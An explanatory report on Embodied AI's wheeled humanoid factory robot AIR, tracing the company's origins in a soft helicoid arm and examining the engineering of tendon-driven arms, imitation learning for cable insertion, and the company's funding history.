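# AIR, the factory humanoid robot from the Swiss company Embodied AI

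## What AIR is, and why factories still do this work by hand

AIR is a humanoid factory robot with a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. Embodied AI, a Lausanne company that grew out of research at the Swiss technical university EPFL, unveiled it in November 2026 at Humanoid Europe, a robotics event in Munich. According to ICTjournal's *Une spin-off de l'EPFL dévoile un robot humanoïde qui apprend au travail* (2026), the company wants AIR to do repetitive but variable manual work, which conventional robots handle badly, and to work beside people without a safety cage. Embodied AI (2026) wrote in its press release that global manufacturers were already testing the robot. AIR does not yet carry the CE marking, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU safety law, which it needs before it can be sold in the EU. The company plans to obtain the marking in 2027.

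"Embodied AI" is both the company's name and the common term for the field of AI that acts through physical machines. The Linux Foundation's *LF AI & Data Foundation Welcomes AIRSEAI* uses the term in the general sense, for a robotics project unrelated to the Lausanne company. This report uses "Embodied AI", capitalized, only for the company and calls the field "robot learning". Older documents call the company Helix Robotics, its name until 2025.

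### Industrial robots and cobots

About 5 million industrial robots were already operating in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year.

A conventional industrial robot is usually a single heavy arm. An engineer programs it to move through a series of positions, which it then repeats very precisely for years. This suits welding car bodies or stacking boxes. But the basic program doesn't account for what is in front of the arm, so the part has to sit exactly where the engineer assumed it would, and the factory needs trays, clamps and feeders to put it there. A fence keeps people away, since a fast, heavy arm can injure anyone in its path.

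A cobot, short for collaborative robot, is an industrial arm that can work alongside people without a fence. It typically moves more slowly than other industrial arms, limits the force it applies and stops when its sensors register an unexpected contact. The announcement of IFR's *Humanoid Robots*, a 2025 position paper, described a significant European focus on cobots and more caution about humanoids. A cobot still runs a program, though. On many models a worker can set the positions by moving the arm by hand, which is much easier than writing code, but the arm then returns to those same positions every time, even if a part is in the wrong place.

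Cameras help with this up to a point. If a metal bracket arrives five centimetres to the left, software can find it in the image and shift the whole path by five centimetres, because the bracket's shape hasn't changed. But soft things don't keep their shape, and a box of mixed parts may hold something different each time. A manufacturer with enough volume can pay for a special machine that removes the variation. Where the products change often, the cost of that machine is hard to earn back, so people keep doing the work by hand.

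### Plugging in a cable

A person plugging in a cable picks it up wherever it hangs, finds the plug, turns it the right way round, feels for the socket and pushes until it clicks. This takes a few seconds and very little thought.

Suppose a robot arm has to do this by following a stored path. The gripper closes at the programmed point, but this cable came out of its box with a different bend, so the plug is two centimetres away and the gripper misses it. Or the gripper catches the plug slightly crooked, and the arm brings it down on the rim of the socket because the engineer assumed a straight plug. The rest of the cable also pulls on the plug, with a force that depends on how the cable lies. Correcting the path for this cable doesn't help, because the next one will be off in some other way.

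Carmakers still fit bundles of cables largely by hand, despite decades of robots on the line. *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (Kienle, Alt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the positions of the cables and their sockets vary by several millimetres, while the plug has to go in with a tolerance of less than one millimetre. Errors too small for the camera to resolve can make the insertion fail.

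One standard remedy is to search by touch. The arm presses the plug down at one point, lifts it if it hits a surface, moves across a little and tries again, until the plug sinks in further than a solid surface would allow. This works, but every extra probe takes time. Kienle and colleagues trained a model to choose the probing points better, using the centre console of an Audi, and got faster and more reliable insertions than with conventional programming. This required about 4,000 recorded attempts by the robot for each of five connectors, and the team added ribs to the plugs so that custom gripper fingers could hold them firmly. In their test data, where the search settings varied at random, the robot failed in 28 of 200 runs at a socket that opened upwards and in 96 of 200 at one that opened sideways. An engineer would pick better settings than random ones, but the gap is large for what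 a person would treat as the same job.

Some cables are flat ribbons, with the wires side by side in a strip. According to *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026), methods for separate wires cannot be applied directly to these cables, and workers still largely fit the metal terminals into their plastic housing by hand.

With more elaborate programming, a robot can plug in hanging cables. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at the chipmaker Analog Devices to plug cables into a test board. It located the board from printed markers, found each connector in a depth image, worked out its position and angle, lined it up with the socket and pushed, while a force sensor checked whether the plug had gone in. If it hadn't, the arm searched in a spiral. The system worked in controlled conditions,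 provided that each plug started within 5 cm of its socket and the cable hung not too far from vertical. But changes in lighting disrupted it, and it had trouble estimating how the plug sat in the gripper. Even a similar connector with a different number of contacts required recalibration and reprogramming. A factory that changes its products a few times a year would have to pay engineers to repeat this work again and again.

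### Teaching by demonstration

He and his colleagues gave up on programming the whole task and had people demonstrate it. Embodied AI takes the same general approach with AIR, so the earlier experiment is a convenient way to introduce the terms.

It begins with teleoperation, in which a person controls each of a robot's movements from a distance. At Analog Devices, the operator moved a small "leader" arm and the real arm copied its joint angles, while a computer recorded the camera images, joint positions and wrist forces 15 times a second.

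In the training that follows, called imitation learning, the software adjusts a neural network until, given the images and readings from any moment in the recordings, its output comes close to what the operator did next. Nobody has to specify where the plug will be or what to do if it hangs crooked, because the demonstrations include examples of these situations, provided the operator encountered them.

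The trained program, called a policy, repeatedly turns camera images and joint readings into the robot's next movements as the robot works. The policy at Analog Devices computed about a second of movement at a time, but the arm carried out only the first fifth of a second before the policy computed a new stretch from fresh images. The main difference from a stored path is that the movement changes with the camera images, for example when the plug hangs further to the left.

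The usual measure of a policy is its success rate, the share of attempts that the robot completes correctly. In a study by He and colleagues, the robot had to pull out a fibre-optic cable, wipe its end on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. They collected roughly 100 demonstrations of each of the three phases and gave each version of the system 48 attempts. The best version, with a wrist camera and a second camera facing the scene, scored 76%, while the version with only the wrist camera scored 36%.

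The 76% score is the number of successful grasps plus the number of successful insertions, divided by 96, so a robot that grasps the plug but fails to put it back still gets half credit. The published figures imply that the best version finished the whole job in between 26 and 31 of its 48 attempts, or 54% to 65%. The board was also on its easiest setting, with no neighbouring cables in the way.

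The learned policy failed when someone removed a red plastic block that had been in the background during training, and again when a cable ran differently along the robot's arm. The team worked around the first problem by cropping the images and the second by guiding the cable with pulleys. So learning from demonstrations handles some kinds of variation much better than a fixed program does, but only variation that resembles the training data, and it isn't always obvious which details of a scene will matter.

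AIR's training also starts with teleoperation. Netzwoche's *Dieser Schweizer Roboter lernt seine Aufgaben direkt in der Fabrik* (2026) reports that a person first steers the robot through a new task while the system records, and can step in later when the robot meets an unfamiliar situation. Embodied AI's published success rates, which average 95% in paid trials, come from its earlier robots, not AIR.

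### Arms that give way

The policy settles how the robot moves. How hard it hits something when it moves wrongly depends a good deal on the body.

Many robot arms have motors in or near their joints, so the shoulder has to move the weight of the elbow and wrist motors as well as the rest of the arm. AIR's motors and gears are in its torso, according to Netzwoche, and pull on cables called tendons to move the arms, much as muscles in the forearm bend the fingers. The arms can therefore be light, and a light arm does less harm than a heavy one if it hits someone at the same speed.

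Embodied AI also wants the arms to be compliant, meaning that they give way when something pushes on them. A compliant arm that bumps into a person presses less hard than a stiff one. Compliance can also help with the cable, since a slightly off-centre plug may slide into its socket where a rigid arm would jam it against the rim. Software can produce a similar effect in a stiff arm by making the motors behave like springs, as He and colleagues did with theirs. Unlike compliance built into the mechanism, though, this depends on the controller working properly.

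An arm that gives way to a person also gives way to the load in its hand, and the hand's exact position is harder to determine. According to BioAlps' *Helix Robotics receives CHF 150,000 from Venture Kick* (2025), a notice about the company under its old name, traditional arms are precise but raise safety concerns near people, while soft robots have promised safety but historically lacked the accuracy and stability that industry needs. Sockets with tolerances below a millimetre are a hard test for any design meant to be both safe and precise.

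An investor in Embodied AI puts AIR's payload, the mass an arm can lift and carry, at up to 5 kg per arm. That is ample for cables but too little for a lot of heavier factory work. Payload usually includes the gripper, so the part itself must weigh somewhat less.

### A human upper body, but no legs

Whether AIR counts as a humanoid depends on the definition. The infographic in IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a robot that looks like a person, typically with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, and that can work in places designed for people without adaptation. AIR has a human-like torso on wheels, so it fits the first part of that description loosely at best. When the French company Genesis AI presented a wheeled robot in June 2026, Marchandon and Lo Nostro of Reuters wrote that it broke from the usual humanoid design. Embodied AI still calls AIR a humanoid, and other makers of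 similar robots call theirs humanoids too.

The argument for a humanlike upper body is that existing benches, shelves and tools suit the height and reach of a person with two hands, so a robot of roughly those proportions can work on the line without the factory rebuilding it. ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, gives the same reason for trying humanoids in a hospital department that cleans surgical instruments, where conveyors and automated vehicles cannot manage the fine, varied handling. Two arms are especially useful for cables, because one can hold the cable while the other guides the plug. He and colleagues expect that threading a cable through a narrow opening will probably take two arms working together.

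None of that strictly requires a humanoid. A customer already uses Embodied AI's earlier product, a fixed workstation with two robot arms, on its production line. AIR's main addition is the base, which should let a factory move the robot to wherever the work is.

Legs would do that too, but a two-legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, even while it stands at a bench, and every reach or lift shifts its weight. If it loses power, it may fall on somebody. A wheeled base that is wide enough stays upright by itself and gives the arms a steady platform. SiliconANGLE reports that the company Humanoid, which makes both a wheeled and a two-legged model, intends the wheeled one mainly for industrial work for this reason.

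Wheels should also save energy, since a robot on wheels uses none to hold itself up. That would help, because a humanoid's battery does not yet last a full working day, according to IFR's infographic. Good figures for the saving are hard to find. Springwise reports that combining legs and wheels made a robot from the Swiss company Swiss-Mile five times faster and gave it ten times the range, but that robot has four legs and was built for travelling, while AIR will presumably be parked at a workstation most of the time.

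A robot on wheels can't climb stairs or cross rough ground. The Robot Report, writing about a similar design from the Chinese company AI² Robotics, weighs this limitation against a much lower production cost, better durability and lower regulatory hurdles. The limitation seems fairly easy to accept on a factory floor that is already flat enough for trolleys and forklifts.

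## The soft robot arm and the company founded on it, 2023 to 2025

Embodied AI began with a soft robot arm modelled on an elephant's trunk. Qinghua Guan, Francesco Stella, Cosimo Della Santina and colleagues presented the design in 2023 in *Trimmed helicoids*, a paper in *npj Robotics*. The arm was a joint project of TU Delft and Josie Hughes's CREATE Lab at EPFL. Stella is now chief executive of Embodied AI.

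The arm was meant to avoid the trade-off between safety and precision. The links of a rigid arm hardly deform, so a controller can calculate the hand's position from the joint angles. A soft arm's rubbery body can bend anywhere along its length, and its shape depends on its weight, the load and even the pose it held a minute earlier.

### Bending an arm without squashing it

A common way to move a soft arm is to run cables along its sides and pull them with motors. Pulling a cable bends the arm towards that cable's side but also squashes the arm lengthwise.

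Suppose a cable runs along a segment of the arm at a distance *d* from its centre, and a motor pulls it with a force *T*. The segment shortens by *T*/*K*axial and bends through an angle of *Td*/*K*bend, where *K*axial is its stiffness against compression and *K*bend its stiffness against bending. Dividing the angle by the shortening gives:

bending per unit of shortening = *d* × *K*axial / *K*bend

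Designers want this ratio to be large. Making a plain tube from softer rubber doesn't help, because it lowers both stiffnesses by the same factor. In the simplest beam theory, when a motor reels in a cable along the wall of a thin-walled tube, a third of the cable's travel goes into shortening the tube rather than bending it, whatever the tube's size or material. Bending such a tube, 6 cm across, by 90 degrees would shorten it by about 2.4 cm.

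According to *Data-Driven Precision Control of Soft Helicoid Robots* (2026), plain hollow cylinders tend to bulge and buckle when cables pull on them. Reeling in more cable then no longer reliably produces more bending, so a controller has little basis for setting the cable length.

### What the cut in the spiral does

A helicoid is the surface of a spiral ramp. The ramp climbs gently at its outer edge but is almost vertical near the centre, where it rises the same height over a much shorter turn.

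The steep material in the middle resists compression, while the flatter material at the edge flexes like the coils of a spring. Bending mostly stretches and squeezes the outer edge, so a flexible edge makes the whole structure easy to bend. EPFL's announcement of the arm, *Soft, elephant trunk-like robot for close interaction with humans*, also describes an inner part that resists squashing and an outer part that bends easily.

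*Design of Trimmed Helicoid Soft-Rigid Hybrid Robots* (2025) defines the trimmed structure as interlocking helices with a cylinder cut out of the middle, and compares it to a wave spring, which is coiled from a wavy strip. A wider cut removes more of the steep material, which should reduce the resistance to compression faster than the resistance to bending. The designer can therefore choose the ratio in the formula above, which is largely fixed in a plain tube.

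*Toward Long-Lasting Large-Scale Soft Robots* (Stella, Pei and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, defines the shape with five parameters: the size of the hole, the length, the outer radius, the number of helicoids and their thickness. Varying a few of them changes the overall stiffness as well as the ratio. The hole also leaves room for wires to a camera or a gripper, which *Data-Driven Precision Control of Soft Helicoid Robots* gives as a reason for keeping it wide.

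Guan and Stella used a computer model to choose the arm's dimensions. They trimmed and adjusted a surface in the model to look for the shape with the largest workspace (the region the tip can reach) and the greatest compliance. They told EPFL that the models were accurate enough for them to build only one version of the arm. The next version kept the shape but used a different material.

### Nine motors

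The complete arm, called Helix, had five helicoid modules joined end to end and nine motors that pulled on its cables. In the version that Stella and colleagues tested, three motors moved the first module, three moved the second and third together, and three moved the fourth and fifth together. The arm therefore had three segments, and the motors could control how much each segment was compressed, how far it bent and in which direction.

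If a segment bends into an arc of a circle, a cable along the inside of the bend is shorter than the centre line by its distance from that line multiplied by the bending angle in radians. With three cables evenly spaced around a segment, each 3 cm from the centre, a 90-degree bend towards one cable requires its motor to reel in about 4.7 cm, while the other two motors each let out about 2.4 cm. Reeling in all three equally compresses the segment without bending it.

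A controller can compute these lengths from the shape it needs without checking the result, which is called open-loop control. This works only if the arm takes the computed shape, so it is important that the structure bends predictably. In a whole arm, the cables for the far segments also have to pass the near segments and can pull them out of position.

In its announcement, EPFL attributes the arm's performance partly to "distributed actuation", which it defines as placing several actuators throughout a structure. But Stella and colleagues label a motorized base in their drawing of Helix. Presumably the designers spread the cables' pulling points along the arm and kept the motors together at one end, which keeps the moving part light.

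### How well the arm repeats a movement

The announcement also calls the arm highly precise and inherently safe around people. It gives no figures for the arm's precision, its workspace, the load it could carry or the force it would exert on a person.

Stella and colleagues published measurements of the arm's repeatability, its ability to make the same movement again and end up in the same place. Rubbery plastics lose some of the energy used to bend them as heat, and after a long bend they return slowly or not quite all the way. Their shape therefore depends partly on past movement, an effect engineers call hysteresis. This is a serious problem for an open-loop controller because the same cable lengths can give different positions.

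To measure the effect, the team first held the arm in a strongly bent pose for up to four minutes. The motors then drove it around the same closed path for 50 minutes while a motion-capture system tracked it. A second series varied how strongly the arm was bent at the start. Longer and stronger bends displaced the path further, and the displacement shrank over the following cycles. The largest displacement was 13 mm, or 1.5% of the arm's length. That may be tolerable for picking up fruit, but it is far too large for a cable connector with a tolerance of less than a millimetre.

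The team then looked for a better plastic. They printed the same module in five combinations of material and process and tested each in three ways. A machine squeezed the module to 70% of its length, a conventional robot arm bent it by 52.5 degrees and let go, and three motors moved it in a circle for 90 minutes. In the table below, TPU is thermoplastic polyurethane, a rubbery plastic. Drift is the relative change in the module's average bend over the 90 minutes.

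| Material and process | Cost per module | Stiffness in compression | Energy lost in a squeeze | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU, melted filament | about $5 | 1.07 N/mm | 18% | 15% |
| TPU, laser-sintered powder | about $28 | 1.13 N/mm | 12% | 8% |
| TPU, powder fused layer by layer | about $80 | 0.57 N/mm | 14% | 7% |
| F80 resin, cured with light | about $5 | 0.28 N/mm | 3% | 2% |
| EPU 40 resin, cured with light | about $40 | 0.29 N/mm | 10% | 8% |

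The original arm used the melted filament, which drifted the most. F80 was clearly the best at returning to its shape, and it was cheap. But it was too soft to support the assembled arm, so the team settled on the laser-sintered TPU as a compromise. At $28 each, the five modules would cost about $140, excluding the motors.

With the new plastic and the old shape, the worst displacement fell to about 3 mm, a quarter of its earlier value. The paper's abstract reports this as a 75% reduction in repeatability errors, but that figure describes the extreme cases. The average displacement fell by half after bends lasting between 20 seconds and two minutes, and by only a quarter in most of the tests that varied the strength of the bend. The new arm also settled into a steady path within two cycles, much sooner than the old one.

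This is real progress, especially for a change of material alone, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. A displacement of 3 mm is still several times the tolerance of a tight socket, and repeatability is the easier part of precision, since an arm can return reliably to the wrong place. Cameras or touch sensors could correct some of the error, but the precision would then no longer come from the arm's structure. The paper also reports no test in which the arm carried a load or touched a person. It is very plausible that a light, rubbery arm does little harm, but how much harm it does depends on its speed, its load and the tool it holds.

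Precise control remains an open problem in later work on similar arms. *A Bioinspired Soft Manipulator Based on Wave Spring Structure* lists it as one of two basic bottlenecks for soft arms and names hysteresis among the causes. Another approach is to build sensors into the structure so that a controller can measure the arm's shape instead of assuming it. *Printed helicoids with embedded air channels make sensorized segments* (2026) describes one way to do this.

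### Helix Robotics

EPFL announced in 2023 that the researchers had filed a patent and launched a joint EPFL and TU Delft start-up, Helix Robotics. The company chose food handling and laboratory automation as its first uses, which suited a gentle arm whose position could be off by a few millimetres. They also suited Hughes, who, according to Dubacher's *They call it "Soft Robotics"* (2025), came to EPFL from Cambridge in 2021 to set up a soft robotics laboratory and picked food and agriculture as its field of application.

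By August 2024 the team had five members, according to *CHF 40,000 for soft robot manipulators, automated gentle organoid sorting* (2024) from Venture Kick, a Swiss programme that supports start-ups in stages. Stella was chief executive, Kai Junge led hardware, Max Polzin led software, and the two professors, Hughes and Della Santina, were chief scientific officers. Half a year later Junge had become chief technology officer and Polzin chief operating officer, according to BioAlps.

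A copy of Embodied AI's team page describes the three executives' backgrounds. Stella has a doctorate in robotics and AI from EPFL and spent time at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Junge wrote his doctorate at EPFL on dexterous manipulation, which is closer to AIR's factory work than to trunk-like arms. Polzin was previously technical lead at Seervision and is now responsible for finding partners and customers.

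Venture Kick names Stella, Hughes and Della Santina as the inventors of the technology and says a European patent protects it. Guan, the first author of the 2023 paper, is not listed as an inventor or team member, although EPFL credits him and Stella with leading the robot's creation.

The company's first sale was to MIT. Its profile in the Swiss start-up directory startup.ch, *Embodied AI SA*, dates the sale to 15 August 2024 and describes the robot as a minimum viable product, an early version with just enough functions to be useful to a customer. The profile doesn't give the price or name the laboratory. MIT already had ties to the team through Stella, who had spent time there and written papers with the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus. Rus is also an author of *Design of Trimmed Helicoid Soft-Rigid Hybrid Robots*. A university's interest in a research robot is a good sign for the research,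 but it is weaker evidence of demand from food companies, the intended market.

The arm also still lacked parts that a finished product would need. In October 2024 Hughes and Stella were supervising a master's student at the Politecnico di Torino who was working on a gripper for it. Peirone (2024), in *Design of a compliant gripper and inverse kinematics control*, set out to make Helix pick up and put down objects at speed, using the energy that a soft body stores when it bends. The same springiness that reduces the arm's precision would help power these movements.

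### Grants and founding dates

Venture Kick awarded the team CHF 40,000 in August 2024 to bring the technology to technology readiness level 5 out of 9, at which developers have validated it in a relevant environment but don't yet have a finished product. In February 2025 Helix Robotics won the programme's third stage. BioAlps put the funding at CHF 150,000, which the team planned to spend on business development staff and a marketing campaign. This sum probably includes the earlier CHF 40,000, since Venture Kick provides at most CHF 150,000, according to startup.ch.

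The company then joined ESA BIC Switzerland, a European Space Agency incubator for start-ups that use space technology on Earth or adapt ordinary technology for space. Parsers VC's *Embodied AI SA*, a page in an investment database, dates the news of the company's entry to 26 January 2026 and lists funding of about $234,000 on the same day. FounderNest's *Embodied AI*, a similar profile, lists a grant of almost the same size five days earlier. Neither names the source of the money, but the timing suggests it came from the incubator.

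All this is very little for a company that builds robots. FounderNest's total is just under $400,000.

The same databases give different founding dates for the company. FounderNest gives 2023, the year EPFL announced the start-up. The researchers were using the name Helix Robotics by then but hadn't yet registered a company. In August 2024, eleven days after the sale to MIT, Venture Kick still called it "soon-to-be-incorporated". The date on startup.ch, July 2025, is when the company was legally founded.

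By then the name had also changed. BioAlps reported in February 2025 that Helix Robotics was rebranding as Embodied AI, so the founders apparently never registered a company under the old name. "Helix" referred to the shape of the arm. The new name isn't tied to any particular mechanism, which later proved useful.

### From a soft arm to a humanoid

The company's product stayed the same when its name changed. In February 2025 it was still promising the first commercial soft arm, for food handling and laboratories, though it also argued in its announcement that advances in AI were making robots more adaptable. Public descriptions from early 2026 are similar. Parsers VC describes a company building a soft arm together with AI foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. ESA's page on the company, *Embodied AI*, covers an incubation period from 2026 to 2028 and describes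 soft arms for delicate objects and unpredictable environments, with space robotics as the application. None of these pages mentions a humanoid.

In November 2026 Embodied AI said that it had built AIR in nine months, which would put the start at about February 2026, weeks after the company entered the incubator. The decision to build a humanoid could well be older, because start-ups often write their directory descriptions months in advance for an application, and directories are slow to update them. But there is no public evidence of a humanoid project before 2026, and the company may have changed its mind around the turn of the year.

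The founders do not appear to have explained the change publicly, and neither ICTjournal nor Netzwoche gave a reason when covering the launch. The company may have changed course because the arm was still imprecise, which matters much more in electronics and car assembly than in food handling. Customers may also have been more interested in the company's learning software than in its unusual arm. These explanations are guesses, and both could be true.

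Some of the engineering carried over from the soft arm. AIR's arms, like Helix, move by cables and have their motors outside the moving part, though AIR's motors are in the torso and Helix's are in the base. AIR's arms also give way on contact. ICTjournal reports that the company presents this mechanical design as a central element of the robot's safety, which was also the argument for the soft arm.

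AIR no longer seems to use the trimmed helicoid, since neither ICTjournal nor Netzwoche mentions it in connection with the robot. If so, the measurements on Helix are not evidence of how precise or durable the new arms are. Startup.ch describes the patented invention as a structure whose stiffness designers can control independently, so the European patent might not cover a cable-driven arm without that structure.

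## The tendon-driven body built in 2026

Each of AIR's arms weighs about 2 kg and can lift up to 5 kg. ICTjournal and Netzwoche both attribute these figures to Look AI Ventures, which has an incentive to quote favorable numbers because it is an investor in Embodied AI. The heaviest parts, including the motors, are in the torso.

The arm's 2 kg weight presumably excludes the motors that do the lifting, which makes its ability to lift two and a half times that weight less remarkable. The two articles' descriptions of the body give no figures for reach, speed, repeatability or battery life, and they don't cover the hands. For cable work, the biggest gaps are the repeatability and the hands. ICTjournal gives no price either, although the company plans to start taking orders.

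### Moving the motors into the torso

A motor that swings an arm from the shoulder works against the arm's moment of inertia, its resistance to speeding up or slowing down as it turns. A part of mass *m* at a distance *r* from the shoulder contributes:

inertia = *m* × *r*²

Suppose an elbow motor weighs 0.5 kg and sits 0.4 m from the shoulder. It adds 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 kg·m² to the arm's moment of inertia about the shoulder, and moving it to the torso removes all of that. The dimensions in this and the following calculations are illustrative, not AIR's. A uniform 2 kg rod 0.6 m long has an inertia of 0.24 kg·m² about its end, so the motor would add a third. A wrist motor of the same mass would add more because it is farther from the shoulder.

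Besides making collisions milder, lower inertia lets the arm start and stop faster.

But some of the motor's inertia still affects the arm wherever the motor sits. Pushing the arm also spins the rotor, the rotating part of the motor, and the gears make it turn many times for each turn of the joint. The inertia this adds at the joint is the rotor's own inertia multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. Behind a 100:1 gear, a small rotor of 0.00001 kg·m² adds 0.1 kg·m², which is more than moving the motor to the torso saved. Behind a 10:1 gear, it adds only 0.001 kg·m².

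So a light arm can still feel heavy to someone who pushes it. A slightly stretchy cable helps in the first instant of a collision, because it can stretch before the rotor has to move. A low gear ratio helps more, but it requires a motor with more torque, which is usually bigger and heavier. This is a good argument for a design like AIR's, because a heavy motor does much less harm in the torso than in the elbow. Neither article gives the gear ratio, so it is unclear whether Embodied AI took advantage of this.

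### How hard the cables pull

A cable turns a joint by pulling on the rim of a pulley, and the torque is the cable's tension times the pulley's radius. Holding 5 kg at 0.6 m from the shoulder takes 5 × 9.8 × 0.6 = 29 N·m of torque. If the shoulder pulley has a radius of 3 cm, the cable needs a tension of about 980 N, roughly the weight of a 100 kg mass. A 2 kg arm with its centre of mass halfway along adds about 200 N.

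A larger pulley reduces the tension but makes the shoulder bulkier, and the motor has to reel in more cable for the same movement. Bending the elbow also reduces the tension. With the load only 0.3 m from the shoulder, the cable pulls half as hard. *RAIPAL* (2026), a paper on the design of a humanoid arm, describes how people also draw their arms in for heavy work, which shortens the lever, and extend them for fast movements.

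The paper also treats endurance as part of an arm's strength, because heat builds up in the motors and electronics and limits how long they can sustain a torque. An electric motor heats up even when it holds a load still. "Up to 5 kg" could therefore mean 5 kg at full stretch for a whole shift, or 5 kg close to the chest for a few seconds.

Cables can only pull, so a joint needs a second cable, or a spring, to bring it back. *Motor Unit*, a page of technical documentation for a robot hand, describes the usual arrangement, in which each motor drives two cables that pull the joint in opposite directions. Both have to stay taut. If one goes slack, the motor turns a little without moving the joint whenever it changes direction, and the hand ends up slightly out of position. Engineers prevent this by tightening the cables in advance, which increases friction and wear.

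The cable for the elbow also has to pass the shoulder. If it runs around a pulley with a 3 cm radius there, raising the upper arm by 90 degrees changes the length of its path by 4.7 cm. If the elbow pulley were the same size and the motor stayed still, the elbow would also bend by 90 degrees. The controller can compensate by reeling cable in or out, much as it had to for the far segments of the company's soft arm. Or the designer can route the cables so that the shoulder doesn't move the elbow. *D3-ARM* (2025) presents a fully decoupled cable-driven arm, in which moving one joint doesn't disturb the others.

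### Stretch

Suppose the cable holding the 5 kg load is half a metre long and stretches by 0.2%, or 1 mm, under the tension. The joint then turns by a thirtieth of a radian, about 2 degrees, and the hand sinks by 2 cm. The arm magnifies the stretch twentyfold because it is 20 times as long as the pulley's radius.

A plug and its cable weigh far less than 5 kg, but an extra 200 g would still lower the hand by 0.8 mm, and sockets can have tolerances below a millimetre. Doubling the pulley's radius would cut the sag to a quarter. The tension would halve, which would halve the stretch, and each millimetre of stretch would turn the joint half as far.

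A controller can correct for cable stretch if it can measure it. A sensor on the motor measures only how much cable the motor has reeled in, so the robot also needs sensors at the joints to measure their actual positions. *RAIPAL* argues more generally that an arm can yield on contact and still be precise if it keeps measuring and correcting its position. AIR's cameras could also help, within the limits of their resolution.

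### Friction

A cable that slides around a fixed guide loses part of its pull to friction. The capstan equation, named after the drum that sailors wind ropes around, gives the loss:

pull at the motor = pull at the joint × *e*^(*μθ*)

Here *e* is about 2.718, *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *θ* is the total angle, in radians, through which the cable bends. The growth is exponential because the cable presses on each part of the guide in proportion to its tension there, so friction removes the same percentage of the remaining pull with every degree of bend.

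With a fairly low friction coefficient of 0.1, a total bend of 180 degrees means that the motor has to pull 37% harder than the joint requires. At 360 degrees it has to pull 87% harder, and at 720 degrees three and a half times as hard. The bends in a route from the torso past the shoulder and elbow to the wrist can easily add up to a large angle, which changes as the arm moves.

Friction also makes it harder to judge the load from the motor's pull. It opposes whichever way the cable is about to move, so it works against the motor when the arm lifts a load but helps it when the arm holds one. In the example with 980 N at the joint and a 180-degree bend, the motor has to pull with 1,340 N to raise the load but can let the tension drop to about 720 N before the load comes down. Between those two tensions, the arm doesn't move. If the motor pulls with 980 N and the arm is still, the load could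 be anything from 3.7 to 6.8 kg. A robot needs a much better estimate to detect a plug clicking into place or contact with a person.

Pulleys on ball bearings avoid most of this, because the cable rolls with the pulley instead of sliding over it. But they take up space and add weight to the arm, which the designers were trying to reduce.

### Wear and simulation

Cables wear out because their strands rub against each other each time they bend around a pulley. Over many cycles, a cable lengthens and may fray, so the robot's precision changes with age unless someone retightens the cables and recalibrates the robot.

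Tendons also complicate simulation, which roboticists use to test controllers and train policies without risking a real machine. The simplest simulated robot has a motor at each joint that applies torque directly. A realistic model of a tendon-driven arm must include cable stretch, friction in both directions and the effect of each joint on the cables that pass it. If these are modelled inaccurately, a policy may learn movements that the real arm can't reproduce.

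Embodied AI had this problem itself. In *Robotics master thesis*, a January 2026 advertisement for student projects with EPFL's CREATE Lab, the company wrote that novel hardware is not yet standard in simulators. One of the projects was to build a model of a tendon-driven humanoid in the simulator Isaac Sim, starting with the arms, and match it to real hardware.

### Three other tendon-driven robots

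Other companies have been working on these problems for a long time. The WAM (whole arm manipulator) is a cable-driven arm that originated at MIT and that Barrett Technology turned into a product, according to *The harmonious robot*. It is a single arm with a 1 m reach, used mostly for research.

Barrett Technology tries to combine very stiff cables, which limit stretch, with very light moving parts. Its *WAM FAQ* describes either one as easy to achieve but both together as extremely difficult. To limit friction, the company runs the cables between cylinders instead of using gears, which have either high friction or noticeable play between their teeth, according to its *Mechanical and Electrical Architecture*. The FAQ puts the remaining friction so low that a push equal to the weight of 100 g moves the arm, which lets the controller regulate the contact force without a force sensor.

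The WAM therefore gives way because its motors are easy to push backwards, not because its cables are soft. An arm like this needs brakes or another safeguard to hold a load when the power fails.

Barrett Technology's *WAM Arm* gives a repeatability of 2 mm for the standard seven-joint model and 0.2 mm for the high-precision model. Sensors at the joints may explain the difference, since the FAQ lists joint positions as an optional addition to the motor positions. The standard model would need a camera or a search by touch to fit a part into a tight socket. Even stiff, well-designed cables therefore don't guarantee sub-millimetre repeatability.

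The cables need considerable maintenance. Barrett Technology's *WAM Wrist Cable Tensioning Instructions* (2010) explains how to tighten cables that have come loose after long use, with help from a motorized tensioner in the wrist, and recommends recalibrating the arm afterwards. Replacing the cables is more work, and the company's maintenance guide for them, *WAM Arm* (2008), runs to 46 pages. A laboratory can tolerate this upkeep, but a factory operator would want to know how often it would stop the production line.

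NEO, a two-legged home robot from 1X, is a more recent example. Contrary Research, which publishes analyses for investors, traces NEO's drive to the company's early years as Halodi Robotics. The founders rejected high-ratio gears because they create friction and add inertia at the joint, and built a cable transmission with low-friction motors instead.

1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes the same approach in the robot's hands, which have gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1. It contrasts these with the 100:1 and 200:1 gears common in robot hands, in which friction absorbs the contact force before it reaches the motor. 1X makes its own tendons. It reports that the hands have a positioning accuracy of 0.2 mm and that the wrist joints lasted well beyond 2 million cycles under high loads.

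Two million cycles is a lot for a home robot but not for a factory robot. A joint that bends once every 10 seconds, 16 hours a day, reaches two million cycles in just under a year.

The motors for NEO's hands are in the forearms, so the hand tendons only have to cross the wrist. If Netzwoche's description is complete, AIR's motors are all in the torso, which makes the arms lighter but requires longer tendons that cross more joints. Other things being equal, AIR should therefore have more trouble with stretch and friction than NEO, particularly at the wrist and the gripper.

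| | AIR | WAM, seven joints | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | about 2 kg per arm, presumably without motors | 27 kg for the whole arm | 30 kg for the whole robot |
| Payload per arm | up to 5 kg | 3 kg, or 6 kg in the high-payload version | 8 kg |
| Repeatability | not given | 2 mm, or 0.2 mm in the high-precision version | 0.1 mm, for the tendon drive |

The NEO figures in the table come from 1X's specifications, converted from pounds. The masses aren't comparable because each covers a different part of the machine. The 0.1 mm figure for the drive also does not mean 0.1 mm at the fingertips.

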